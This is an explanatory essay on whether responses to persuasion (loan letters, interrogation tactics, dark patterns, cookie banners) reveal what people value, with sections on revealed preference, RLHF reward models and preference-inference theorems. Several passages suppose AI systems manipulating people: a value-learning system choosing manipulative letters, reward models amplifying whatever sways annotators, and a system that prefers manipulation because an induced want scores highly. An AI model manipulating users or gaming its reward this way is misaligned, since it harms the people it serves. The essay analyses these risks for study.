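# Can responses to persuasion attempts ground inferences about what people value?

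## What is being inferred when someone responds to persuasion?

A persuasion attempt is a message, interface or conversation designed to make a person believe, want or do something. Advertisers, political campaigns, charities, app designers and AI systems all make such attempts, and many of them record whether people then click, buy, consent, donate or leave a good rating. Economists, companies and AI developers often treat these records as evidence of what people want. But the records also measure how well the attempt worked, and it is hard to separate that from what people want.

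A field experiment in South Africa quantifies the difficulty. In September and October 2003, a consumer lender posted loan offers to 53,194 former clients, and *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010) analyses who applied. The clients knew the product well because they had taken an average of four earlier loans each. The loans were small and expensive, typically 1,000 rand (about $150) over four months. The lender randomly set the interest rate on each offer between 3.25% and 11.75% a month. It also independently randomised eight features of the letter, including a photograph of a smiling person, the number of example loans in a table, a suggested use for the money, a comparison with competitors' rates and a raffle for mobile phones. Because both the rate and these features were randomised, the researchers could express the effect of a photograph as an equivalent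 change in the interest rate.

Overall, 8.5% of clients applied before their deadline. Each cut of one percentage point in the monthly rate added about 0.3 points to that figure. Three features of the letter did more:

| Feature | Compared with | Rise in applications (points) | Equivalent cut in monthly rate (points) | Men only | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's photograph | Man's photograph | 0.57 | 1.97 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
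| One example loan | Four example loans | 0.68 | 2.34 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| No particular use suggested | A specific use suggested | 0.59 | 2.03 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

A cut of two percentage points is about a quarter of the average monthly rate offered, 7.93%. The lender charged interest on the original sum for the whole term, so on a four-month loan of 1,000 rand, the cut saves the borrower 80 rand of roughly 317 rand in interest.

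The result is less certain than some retellings suggest. A joint test of all the content features gives a p-value of .07 for applications and .04 for loans obtained, and with thirteen content variables in the regression, chance alone should produce roughly one significant result. None of the estimates for women is statistically significant, though they are too imprecise to rule out large effects. *Marketing Effects in a Consumer Credit Market in South Africa*, a summary by the poverty-research centre J-PAL, reports significant effects for all eight features, but the paper finds them for only three. *Persuasion*, a review of the field evidence by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), lists the photograph's comparison group as letters with no photograph, but the regression compares a woman's photograph with a man's. Letters with no photograph did not differ detectably from letters with a man's.

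### Reading the applications

Suppose an observer sees only the applications. If 8.5% of people apply when the letter has a man's photograph, 10,000 such letters bring in about 850 applications, and 10,000 letters with a woman's photograph bring in about 907. A naive observer concludes that 907 people in the second group preferred the loan to no loan, and that this group wanted loans slightly more than the first. With the price data, the observer might also conclude that the second group valued the loan as if its monthly interest rate were two percentage points lower.

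But the two groups received the same range of offers from the same lender. Most of the 907 would have applied anyway, and we can't tell from the record which 57 or so would not have. The 57 is also a net figure, so if the woman's photograph put some clients off, it drew in more than 57 others.

Clients might still have learned something from the photograph that made the loan worth more to them. Bertrand and colleagues find it implausible that clients looked forward to meeting an attractive loan officer, since most had visited a branch within the past year and knew what to expect there. They also consider whether clients were so close to indifferent that any small thing would sway them. In that case price cuts should have raised applications sharply, but a 13% cut in the interest rate raised them by only 4%. The repayment data are somewhat reassuring, because default did not vary detectably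 with the content of the letter. However, that test covers only 3,944 borrowers, and people can fully repay loans they would rather not have taken.

Sorting this out takes several terms, and one client can illustrate them. He receives the letter with the woman's photograph, and he applies.

His *response* is whatever he then does that someone can record, in this case applying for the loan. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective and comparative evaluations. If the client ranks the loan above no loan on the day he applies, he prefers the loan that day. A *value* is a lasting standard by which a person judges options and his own preferences. The client may value staying out of debt and still prefer the loan the week school fees are due.

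*Susceptibility* is how much a person's response changes because of the attempt, whatever the person values. The experiment measures it for groups. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use a related quantity, the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who received the message and would not otherwise have acted:

persuasion rate = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / [(e_T − e_C) × (1 − y_0)]

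Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that act, e_T and e_C are the shares that received the message, and y_0 is the share that would act with no message. The figure for the photograph is 0.7%, which is a lower bound because it is calculated as if everyone had read the letter. Nobody can compute the figure for our client, because the client received only one of the two letters.

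*Endorsement* is a person's approval of a choice or preference by his own standards, knowing how it came about. If the client learned that the letter would not have persuaded him with a man's photograph, he might still be glad of the money, or he might feel that the lender had manipulated him. The experiment tracked applications, loans, repayment and borrowing elsewhere, none of which shows whether clients endorsed their choices. Philosophers also discuss a more demanding standard, "ideally considered" preferences, which are those a person would have after calm and error-free deliberation with all the relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no easy way to work out what those would be. Endorsement, by contrast, is an actual judgement, so one can ask the person for it.

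The *push* of a persuasion attempt is the direction in which it moves responses. The letter pushes towards borrowing, so a client who throws it away has gone against the push. A *frame* is a feature of how a choice is presented that affects the choice but not how good the options are for the chooser. The photograph is plausibly a frame. The application deadline, which the lender also randomised, is instead a term of the offer, because a client can use extra time to decide. Two more weeks raised applications by about three points.

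### From choices to preferences

Revealed preference is the method of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and drop mental states altogether. Few economists followed him that far, but the method survived. In its simplest form, it infers that option X is at least as good as option Y for a person if she picks X from some set that also contains Y. The weak axiom of revealed preference keeps such inferences consistent by requiring that if she picks X when Y is available, she does not pick Y and reject X from any other set that contains both.

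A man who would apply for the loan after seeing the woman's photograph, but not after seeing the man's, breaks this condition because he chooses differently between the same two options, loan and no loan. An analyst can restore consistency by treating "a loan offered with a woman's photograph" as a separate good, but this assumes, without showing, that the photograph is part of what he wants. Otherwise, the analyst must accept that something besides his preference affected the choice.

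Whether that admission makes sense depends on what preferences are. Some economists, including Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, hold that standard economics does not deal with mental processes. On a strict version of this view, a preference is just a pattern in choices, so a response cannot fail to reflect it. Mentalists such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman answer that preferences are states of mind that, together with beliefs, help to produce choices. The worry about persuasion needs something like the mentalist view, since it supposes that a person's choice may not match their preference.

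Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) write in *How Are Preferences Revealed?* that economists nearly always assume the preferences revealed by people's choices are their true interests. They name five conditions under which the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. The loan letters clearly meet the last two. The recipients did have experience, but it had not removed the photograph's effect, which makes that effect a bigger problem for the assumption.

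Choice data is still useful. In an online experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent what a person wants: showing it the person's past choices and giving it instructions the person had written. Past choices worked better overall, largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words, but they didn't work better for everyone.

Value learning applies the same method to machines, inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback so that an AI system can act on it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes this as the usual formulation in AI safety research and objects that it assumes preferences are stable enough to infer and then optimise, even though interaction with the system also helps form them. If a system chose letters for the South African lender and inferred what clients want from their applications, it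 would soon send every man the woman's photograph, and the extra applications would register as better service to clients.

A reward model is a model that developers train to predict human ratings or choices, and whose scores they then use to train an AI system. In the usual arrangement, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, human annotators see two answers to the same query and pick the better one. Developers commonly fit these picks with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets

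P(annotator picks answer 1) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

If annotators pick the first answer three times out of four, its score is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the second answer's. The formula has only one score per answer, and that score rises with usefulness and with anything else that makes annotators choose the answer, such as a confident tone.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they have the language model generate answers and adjust it towards the ones that score well. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process called post-training, alongside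 instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. While an economist who misreads the loan applications gets a wrong estimate, a developer who misreads annotators' choices builds a system that produces more of whatever swayed the annotators.

### Information, behaviour and wants

An application can be evidence of different things, depending on how the letter led to it. A letter can give the client information, change his behaviour without changing what he wants, or change what he wants. Bertrand and colleagues formalise part of this. In their model, a client borrows if u − p > 0, where u is what the loan is worth to him and p is its price. An informative letter changes his estimates of u and p. A persuasive letter with content C changes how he decides, so that he borrows if D(u, C) − p > 0. Here D is the worth that governs his choice at that moment,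 while u is still the real worth of the loan to him. They use D both for letters that change his tastes and for letters that only prompt him to act. DellaVigna and Gentzkow similarly distinguish belief-based from preference-based persuasion, and they too acknowledge that they stretch "preference-based" to cover everything that doesn't work through beliefs. Grouping these cases together is harmless for predicting sales, but it hides whether a letter changed what the client wants or only what he does, which is the distinction that matters most for inferring what people value.

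A message can persuade by giving people information. If a letter tells a client truthfully that competitors charge more, his application afterwards is a better guide to his preferences than his earlier silence, though in the experiment this comparison had no detectable effect. If the claim is false, his application shows only that he would want the loan the letter described. The size of the change in his belief does not show whether the claim was true. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) defines persuasive effectiveness as the receiver's shift in belief towards the state the sender prefers. It scores the means of persuasion separately, so a message that impersonates an authority can count as effective and still fail on its means. Information should also matter less to people who already have it. In a study of yogurt advertising that DellaVigna and Gentzkow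 review, the effect on households that had bought the product before was a fifth of the effect on newcomers, and not distinguishable from zero. The lender's clients had all borrowed from it before, which counts against the view that the photograph worked by informing them.

When a persuasion attempt changes what people do but not what they want, the extra responses measure susceptibility. If a client would rather not borrow but applies because a pleasant face kept him reading, his application reveals little about what the loan is worth to him. How much it should still count as evidence is a question of probability. But persuasion that leaves people's wants unchanged can also bring their behaviour closer to those wants. Clients applied more often when they were shown one example loan instead of four, possibly because the longer table made the decision feel like work. If some of them already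 wanted to borrow and the longer table would have put them off, their applications are better evidence of their preferences than their not applying would have been. The take-up figures would be the same whether the extra applicants were susceptible or already wanted to borrow.

Persuasion can also change what someone wants, which calls for a different inference. Some letters suggested using the money to buy an appliance, and such a letter might leave a client wanting a refrigerator he had not thought about before. His application would then correctly reflect his present preference, but it would be a mistake to infer that the lender had met a want he already had. Ethicists disagree about whether the new want should carry the same weight as an existing one. Letters that named a use drew fewer applications than letters that named none, so the experiment provides no evidence that the lender created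 wants in this way.

A single letter could at once inform a client of his rate, hold his attention with a photograph of a face and make him think of a refrigerator. Randomising the features separately shows how much each one affected applications, but not how. The photograph alone might have worked in more than one way. Bertrand and colleagues suspect that the letters worked mostly through quick, intuitive reactions, because the features they had designed to trigger such reactions had a joint effect on applications (p = .06) and those designed to prompt reasoning did not. They call this evidence suggestive, since it is debatable which features belong in which group.

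## How much does a yes tell us when someone worked to get it?

A response can still be evidence of what a person values when a persuasion attempt helped to produce it, though it is usually weaker evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts a number on how much weaker. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false:

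odds after the response = odds before the response × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the response is if the person values the thing as it is if they do not. Doctors use the same kind of ratio to interpret diagnostic tests. According to *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, a test's ratio does not change with how common the disease is, so a doctor can use it for both high-risk and low-risk patients.

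Suppose a shop simply asks 200 people whether they want to buy a product that 100 of them value and 100 do not. Of those who value it, 80 say yes, and so do 20 of the others. The likelihood ratio of a yes is 80/20, or 4. A yes therefore raises the odds that a person values the product from 1:1 to 4:1, which is an 80% chance. A refusal has a likelihood ratio of 20/80 and leaves a 20% chance.

Now suppose the shop pressures people to buy, say with a countdown timer and a salesman who keeps asking. This time 95 of the people who value the product say yes, and so do 60 of those who don't. The ratio for a yes falls to 95/60, about 1.6, and the chance that a buyer values the product falls to 61%. A refusal becomes stronger evidence that someone doesn't value the product. Only 5 of the refusers value it and 40 don't, so the chance that a refuser values it falls from 20% to 11%. The 11% figure assumes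 that hardly anyone who values the product refuses because the pressure made them distrust the shop.

The push weakens a yes even though it worked better on people who value the product. If it put nobody off, it persuaded 15 of the 20 would-be refusers who value the product (75%), compared with 40 of the 80 who don't (50%). It still added more yeses from the second group because that group had more people left to persuade. Had it persuaded the same share of would-be refusers in both groups, the ratio for a refusal would have stayed at 1/4, while the ratio for a yes would still have dropped towards 1.

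What a yes tells us also depends on how many people value the product to begin with. If only one person in ten does, a yes raises the chance that the person values it to 31% without the push and 15% with it.

An informative message can instead make a yes stronger evidence of what someone values. Suppose the shop gives an accurate description that helps people work out whether the product suits them, and 95 of those who value it say yes, along with 5 of the others. A yes is then 19 times as likely from someone who values the product as from someone who doesn't, and the chance that a buyer values it is 95%. Someone who took every answer at face value would be right about 190 of the 200 people, compared with 160 when the shop simply asks and 135 when it pushes.

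### A case where the truth is on record

These rates are invented. Real ones are hard to obtain because a researcher would need an independent way of knowing what people value. Research on interrogation avoids this problem because an experimenter can arrange who is guilty. The same arithmetic applies there, even though a confession is about a fact rather than a value.

In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) paired each student with an accomplice and told the two to solve certain problems alone. In half the sessions the accomplice asked for help, and most students broke the rule by giving it. The experimenter, who did not know which students had helped, then accused every student of sharing answers and asked them to sign a confession. With some students he played down the offence and offered excuses for it,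 a tactic called minimisation. He offered some a deal under which they would only have to come back for another session, and with some he used both tactics. The chances of guilt below assume that half the suspects are guilty.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Likelihood ratio of a confession | Chance of guilt after a confession | Chance of guilt after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
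| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 88% | 36% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 84% | 25% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 82% | 19% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 67% | 19% |

Each tactic made a confession less informative, and using both cut its ratio by 74%. But the 7.67 is imprecise, because the 296 students were spread over eight conditions and the 6% in the first row is about two people.

The table also suggests that some pressure can make responses more informative. Someone who took every confession and every refusal at face value would have been right 70% of the time with neither tactic, 79% with the deal, 82% with minimisation and 72% with both. With no pressure, more than half of the guilty students kept quiet, so a refusal was weak evidence of innocence. Either tactic alone led many more of them to confess, with a modest increase in false confessions, but adding the second tactic mostly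 produced more false confessions. For anyone who sees only the confessions, as a company may see only its sales, pressure makes the evidence less reliable, because they miss the refusals that became more informative.

In interrogation research, the counterpart to the informative message is the information-gathering interview, in which the interviewer builds rapport and asks for a full account. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combines 29 experiments, mostly with American students. Accusatorial methods, which presume guilt and press for a confession, tripled the odds of a false confession compared with plain questions. Information-gathering interviews multiplied the odds of a true confession by about 2.4 compared with plain questions, with no detectable rise in false ones. Applied to the table's rates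 of 46% for true confessions and 6% for false ones, that would give about 67% and 6%, a ratio of 11. Only a handful of the experiments compare these interviews with plain questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Choosing messages by response rate

Companies and campaigns often choose between messages by sending each one to a random group and keeping whichever gets the most responses. The next table compares four ways of approaching the shop's 200 customers.

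| Message | Yes among those who value it | Yes among the others | Yes overall | Chance a yes comes from someone who values it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Informative description | 95% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Mild push | 90% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| Strong push | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 61% |

The tester keeps the strong push, although a yes to it is the weakest evidence of what people value. The informative description is the best of the four for learning this, but the test shows no net change from it because it gained 15 people and lost 15.

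Testing for response tends to favor messages that win over people who don't value the product, because eventually few of those who do are left to persuade. Once 90 in 100 of those who value it say yes, a better message can win at most 10 more, while 70 of the others have yet to say yes. This tendency is stronger when few people value the product. If one in ten does, raising the yes rate among the others by one point brings in as many buyers as raising it by nine points among those who value it.

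A winning message can also make a yes better evidence. If a tiresome order form has been putting off people who want the product, a shorter one might get 95% of them to say yes and leave the others at 20%. It would win the test with 57.5% against the plain question's 50%, and a yes would be slightly better evidence that someone values the product. A shop that tests many messages will probably find some improvements like that. But once those obstacles are gone, further gains have to come mostly from people who don't value the product.

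The error grows if the tester goes on reading a yes as though nobody had pushed. Let p be the share of people who value the product. Using the rates for the plain question, the tester would solve

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.775

and conclude that 96% of people value it, when half do. Similarly, an interrogator who judged tactics by the number of confessions would choose minimisation plus a deal, which in the experiment got confessions from 65% of students instead of 26%.

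### Why more responses do not settle it

A larger sample would not correct this. Trying the strong push on a million customers would establish the overall yes rate as 77.5%, give or take a tenth of a point. That rate fits a population in which half the people value the product, and 95% of those who value it and 60% of those who don't say yes. A buyer then has a 61% chance of valuing the product. The same rate also fits if 90% value it and the yes rates are 80% and 55%, which makes the chance 93%, or if 30% value it and the yes rates are 95% and 70%, which makes it 37%. The million responses are equally probable in all three cases, so they don't change the odds between them.

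*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories in physics that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory to predict, so it hardly matters that no observation will ever favour one over the other. But the difference matters for the shop, because selling the product serves its customers well if 90% of them value it and perhaps badly if 30% do.

Economists and machine-learning researchers have independently run into the same obstacle when inferring what people want from long sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods used in both fields, and in both, more than one set of preferences can account for the same behaviour.

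*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options, sees whether each choice turns out well and adjusts. It proves that an observer who sees only the choices, however long he watches, cannot always tell whether the user misperceives the results. Suppose one option really satisfies a user 60% of the time and another 30%, and he notices every success but also mistakes half of the failures for successes. The options then seem to him to work 80% and 65% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really did work at those rates would, starting from the same beliefs, make each sequence of choices with exactly the same probability.

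Intervening can help because it produces a different kind of data. In the same model, the observer can make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias, who discounts results that contradict what he already believes, keeps choosing it. The test does not expose every bias, because a user who merely overlooks some of his successes experiences the forced failures as an unbiased user does and gives up at the same point. The shop could similarly vary the push and compare groups, though that method has its own assumptions.

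### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the most general version of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can teach him nothing. They call this complete pattern of behaviour the policy, π, and split it into two parts. The reward function R scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. Susceptibility to persuasion belongs in the planner. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

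The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple, and each perfectly predicts the behaviour of the South African lender's client from the previous section. In the first, he wants nothing and simply applies when he sees one photograph and throws the letter away when he sees another. In the second, he is perfectly rational and in each situation wants to do exactly what he does. The third reverses the second, so that he hates everything he does and always picks what he hates most.

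Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help us reject these absurd accounts. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair. The three absurd pairs need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which any account must include in some form. In addition, for every pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, the pair (−p, −R) fits too, and in that pair the person wants the opposite and systematically acts against it. This adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so we can barely use simplicity to distinguish a client who wants to borrow from one who wants to stay out of debt and always does the reverse of what he wants.

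Their further claim, that the intuitively correct pair is more complicated than the absurd ones, has weaker support. They argue for it informally and call it a conjecture. Human wants and biases are complicated, but so is human behaviour, so a complicated account may still be the shortest one that generates it. The argument from minus signs does not depend on this conjecture.

An appendix to the paper applies the model to advertising. A machine-learning system shows people manipulative advertisements and naively infers from their purchases that they like the products. Two explanations fit a person who behaves one way normally and another way after the advertisement. He may be rational throughout and the advertisement gave him a new want, or his wants may be unchanged and the advertisement made his behaviour stop reflecting them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the first far less likely,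 but that judgement doesn't come from the purchases, which are the same either way.

They also show that a system that agrees with them might manipulate people anyway, because it can choose a new want that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose ordinary service is worth 10 to a person. Manipulation is worth 9.5 by his original wants, but would be worth 100 if the new want were genuine. A system that gives the new want a 1% chance of being genuine expects manipulation to be worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so it prefers to manipulate.

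### What it takes to restore the inference

The theorem assumes that a person could have any planner, which nobody believes. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that an observer who starts with a few "normative assumptions" could learn the rest from data. These are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that can't be learned from observation alone. Other researchers have since tried to find out how few of these assumptions are enough.

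In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) first assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This alone can't establish what the person wants, because someone who consistently does the opposite of what he wants also plans the same way everywhere. So they also assume either that the person comes fairly close to getting what he wants or that the observer already knows what he wants in some of the tasks. Either assumption rules out the reversed account. When the researchers trained neural networks on simulated agents with various biases, learning the bias from data could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the losses from the networks' inaccurate planning outweighed this gain.

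Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a stronger result for a narrower problem. Suppose an emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack without knowing who is having one. If she starts treating at a 10% chance, she must regard a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a needless treatment. An observer who knows each patient's chance can therefore infer how she weighs the two errors from the threshold she uses. If patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about 74 decisions are enough to estimate that threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

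The method still works if she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and so makes worse decisions than she could, provided the observer knows this. With more data and a further technical condition, it works even if the observer has to discover which measurements she ignores. But it fails, even with unlimited data, if the observer assumes only that her decisions are close to the best possible. To recover her priorities exactly, the observer needs to know something about what kind of mistakes she makes, not just a limit on how far her decisions fall short in total.

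People whose behaviour is still improving raise a similar issue. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can infer such a person's preferences under some assumptions about how the person learns, but that no method is guaranteed to work under others.

This kind of inference can also work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The assumption that drivers mostly try to take sensible routes is easy to accept.

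Persuasion makes such assumptions harder to defend. Someone who tests messages to see which get the most yeses is in effect searching for situations in which people say yes regardless of what they value, so it is risky to assume that choices made in those situations are close to what people want. People also probably don't decide the same way with a countdown timer as without one. It is more promising to learn what some people want from a separate source of evidence. In the shop example, an observer would need to measure the 95% and 60% in a group whose values are already known, because sales alone can't supply those figures, however many there are.

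### Three prices for chocolate

Even with good data on how a message changes behaviour, someone has to decide whether the message changed what people want or kept them from acting on it. Stuart Armstrong's *Three anchorings* shows how important this decision is, using three cases in which one detail changes what people will pay for chocolates.

In the first case, people think of the last two digits of their social security number, consider whether they would pay that amount for the chocolates, and then name the price they would pay. The digits influence the price they name, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the second, one seller is polite and another is very rude, and Armstrong expects people to pay the rude one less. In the third, one batch of chocolates is delicious and the other is disgusting.

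The pattern in the data is the same each time, but people interpret it differently. Nearly everyone calls the effect of the flavour a preference and the effect of the digits a bias, since hardly anyone thinks people enjoy paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. People disagree about the rude seller, because his manners do not change the chocolate but are arguably reasonable to care about.

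A follow-up, *Anchoring vs taste*, compares two cases in which a person behaves identically. In both, he will pay £1 or £3 for a bar of chocolate, depending on a film clip he has just seen. In one case the clip shows a wheel landing on £0.01 or £100, and in the other it reveals whether the bar contains nuts. The post uses a model of the person's mind to classify the first effect as a bias and the second as a taste. In this model, one part of his mind picks out the facts that bear on a question and another part sets the price, but the clip can also affect the second part directly. The post then adds a rule that only the facts the first part picks out can matter to what he wants, so nuts count and the wheel does not. But the rule is itself a normative assumption, and an imaginary creature whose mind worked the opposite way would pay the same prices while having a taste for wheel results and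 a bias about nuts.

Armstrong finds it encouraging that people so often agree about which influences are biases, since an AI system might learn the assumptions they share. But Armstrong's paper with Mindermann contains evidence that this agreement has limits. Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

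The woman's photograph on the loan letter is probably closest to the case of the rude seller. Calling it a frame, as the previous section did, assumes that a client has no good reason to care whose face is on the letter. Most people would probably accept that assumption, but we can't confirm it from the applications.

The choice of label can change the answer a lot. With the strong push, 155 of the shop's 200 customers say yes. Of these, 95 already valued the product, 20 did not but would have bought it without the push, and 40 did not and bought it because of the push. If the push only kept those 40 people from acting on what they want, 61% of the buyers want what they bought. If it made them want the product, 87% do.

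## How far do responses depart from preferences in experiments?

Researchers usually measure yes rates by making the same offer to two randomly assigned groups, one with a neutral design and the other with a design meant to get a yes. If the neutral group's choices match what people want, the difference between the groups shows how many yeses the second design added. But the neutral design can have its own problems. Studies of conversation often have no neutral version and instead compare what people say before and after the conversation.

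### An offer that is hard to refuse

A dark pattern is an interface designed to confuse, obstruct or manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) ran what they call the first public test of how well such designs work. They told a representative sample of American consumers that a company had automatically enrolled them in an identity theft protection plan, which would be free at first and then carry a monthly fee. They randomly varied what people had to do to decline.

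The control group could accept or decline the plan. The mild version labelled acceptance as the recommended choice, and anyone who picked "other options" then had to state that they did not want to protect their data and give a reason. The aggressive version also made people view timed screens about identity theft and answer a confusing final question. In the final version of the article (2021), 11.3% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% of those who saw the mild version and 41.9% of those who saw the aggressive one.

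At most 44% of the people who accepted the mild version (11.3 out of 25.8), and 27% of those who accepted the aggressive version, would also have accepted the neutral offer. These are upper limits because the pressure may have put off some people who would otherwise have accepted. Luguri and Strahilevitz use similar reasoning to propose that a dark pattern be unlawful if it more than doubles the acceptance rate, since any given acceptance is then more likely than not to be due to the design. Both versions in their experiment would be unlawful under this rule.

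The effect of price is another reason to doubt that the extra acceptances reflect people's preferences. People who weigh an offer against its cost should accept it less often when it costs more, and the South African borrowers did, though only slightly. But when Luguri and Strahilevitz used dark patterns, the plan's price made no detectable difference to how often people accepted it. Any estimate of the plan's value to people based on these acceptances would therefore be meaningless.

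The 2021 version adds a second experiment that tested tactics separately. The most effective were hiding important information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal. Loaded language and claims about the plan's popularity worked moderately well, while telling people to act immediately did not raise acceptance. The most effective tactics keep people from understanding the choice or expressing what they want. They give people little reason to want the plan, so the extra acceptances probably reflect susceptibility rather than a new preference. Luguri and Strahilevitz similarly write that most dark patterns aim to get people to act against their preferences, whereas marketing tries to change those preferences.

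The researchers use the control group's acceptance rate as their measure of true preference. Random assignment makes this rate good for estimating how many acceptances the dark patterns added, but it is less reliable as a measure of how many people wanted the plan. The control group, like the other groups, had been told they were already enrolled, so some may have accepted out of inertia. The aggressive dark patterns made people angry and the mild ones generally did not, but this doesn't show who regretted accepting, because people who went through every screen to decline also had reason to be angry.

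Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version, so raw acceptance rates would overstate the plan's appeal to them in particular. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025, *Behavioural Public Policy*) later found that people in all groups were susceptible to dark patterns and that income, education and age made little difference. If they are right, an analyst can't fix the data by excluding a few vulnerable groups. They also found that dark patterns were less effective when people had to take a further step to pay. A completed payment is therefore probably better evidence of a preference than initial acceptance, although a payment form also deters some people who want the product.

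### Cookie banners

Websites store small files called cookies in visitors' browsers to remember people and often to track them for advertising. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) paid Americans to install a browser extension that showed its own cookie banners. The extension passed participants' choices on to the website whenever it could, so the choices had real consequences. The 563 participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. Each time the extension showed a banner for a new site, it picked one of six designs at random, so the same person saw several.

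The neutral banner had buttons for settings, accepting all cookies and rejecting all but the essential ones. Two banners hid either "accept all" or "reject all" behind the settings button, so choosing the hidden option took an extra click. The others changed the order of the buttons, and one of these also greyed out everything except "accept all". The table shows the results for ordinary browsing, obtained by adding the estimated effect of each design to the rates for the neutral banner. The remaining users accepted only some types of cookie.

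| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" hidden | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept all" hidden | 18% | 23% | 52% |
| "Accept all" first | 65% | 14% | 18% |
| "Accept all" first, others grey | 64% | 12% | 20% |
| "Reject all" first | 61% | 16% | 20% |

Someone with data from only the second banner would conclude that two thirds of people want cookies, while someone with data from only the third would conclude that under a fifth of the same people do. Order and colour changed the figures by only a few percentage points. These results fit the finding that obstruction was among the best tactics for selling the identity-protection plan.

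Accepting the manipulative banner is nevertheless good evidence that the person would have accepted the neutral one. Up to 92% of the people who accepted when "reject all" was hidden would also have accepted the neutral banner (61 out of 66). On the assigned websites, where 65% accepted the neutral banner, the figure is 89%. These figures are much closer to the 94% for the loan letters than to the figure for the identity-protection plan. Hiding "reject all" eliminated about two thirds of rejections in ordinary browsing and three quarters on the assigned sites, so the manipulation was not weak, but it added few acceptances because most people were already accepting. When 61% accept without any manipulation, no cookie banner could fail Luguri and Strahilevitz's legal test, because that rate cannot double.

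Hiding "reject all" mostly weakens the evidence from people who don't reject cookies. On the assigned sites, this cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points but raised acceptances by only 8.3. The rest of the change came from people closing the banner or choosing particular types of cookie. A company that counts everyone who didn't reject as willing to accept cookies would misread many of them.

Smaller experiments partly agree. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most of the 228 participants accepted cookies whether or not the design pushed them to. In a second experiment with 255 people, defaults and obstruction that pushed towards privacy did change choices, as one would expect if more people were left to move in that direction. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from the first page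 raised consent by 22–23 points. This is a larger effect than Farronato and colleagues found, but the estimate is less reliable because the study had only 40 participants.

Closing the banner is harder to interpret. In the United States it usually leaves the website free to use cookies, but 52% of participants thought it meant rejecting them, 22% thought it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure. Farronato and colleagues made the click data considerably more informative by asking people what they thought closing the banner did and reclassifying their responses accordingly. People had closed banners much more often during ordinary browsing than on the assigned sites, but after the correction the two sets of data nearly agreed, with about 62% of users meaning to accept and 30% meaning to reject in both.

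### Is the neutral banner neutral?

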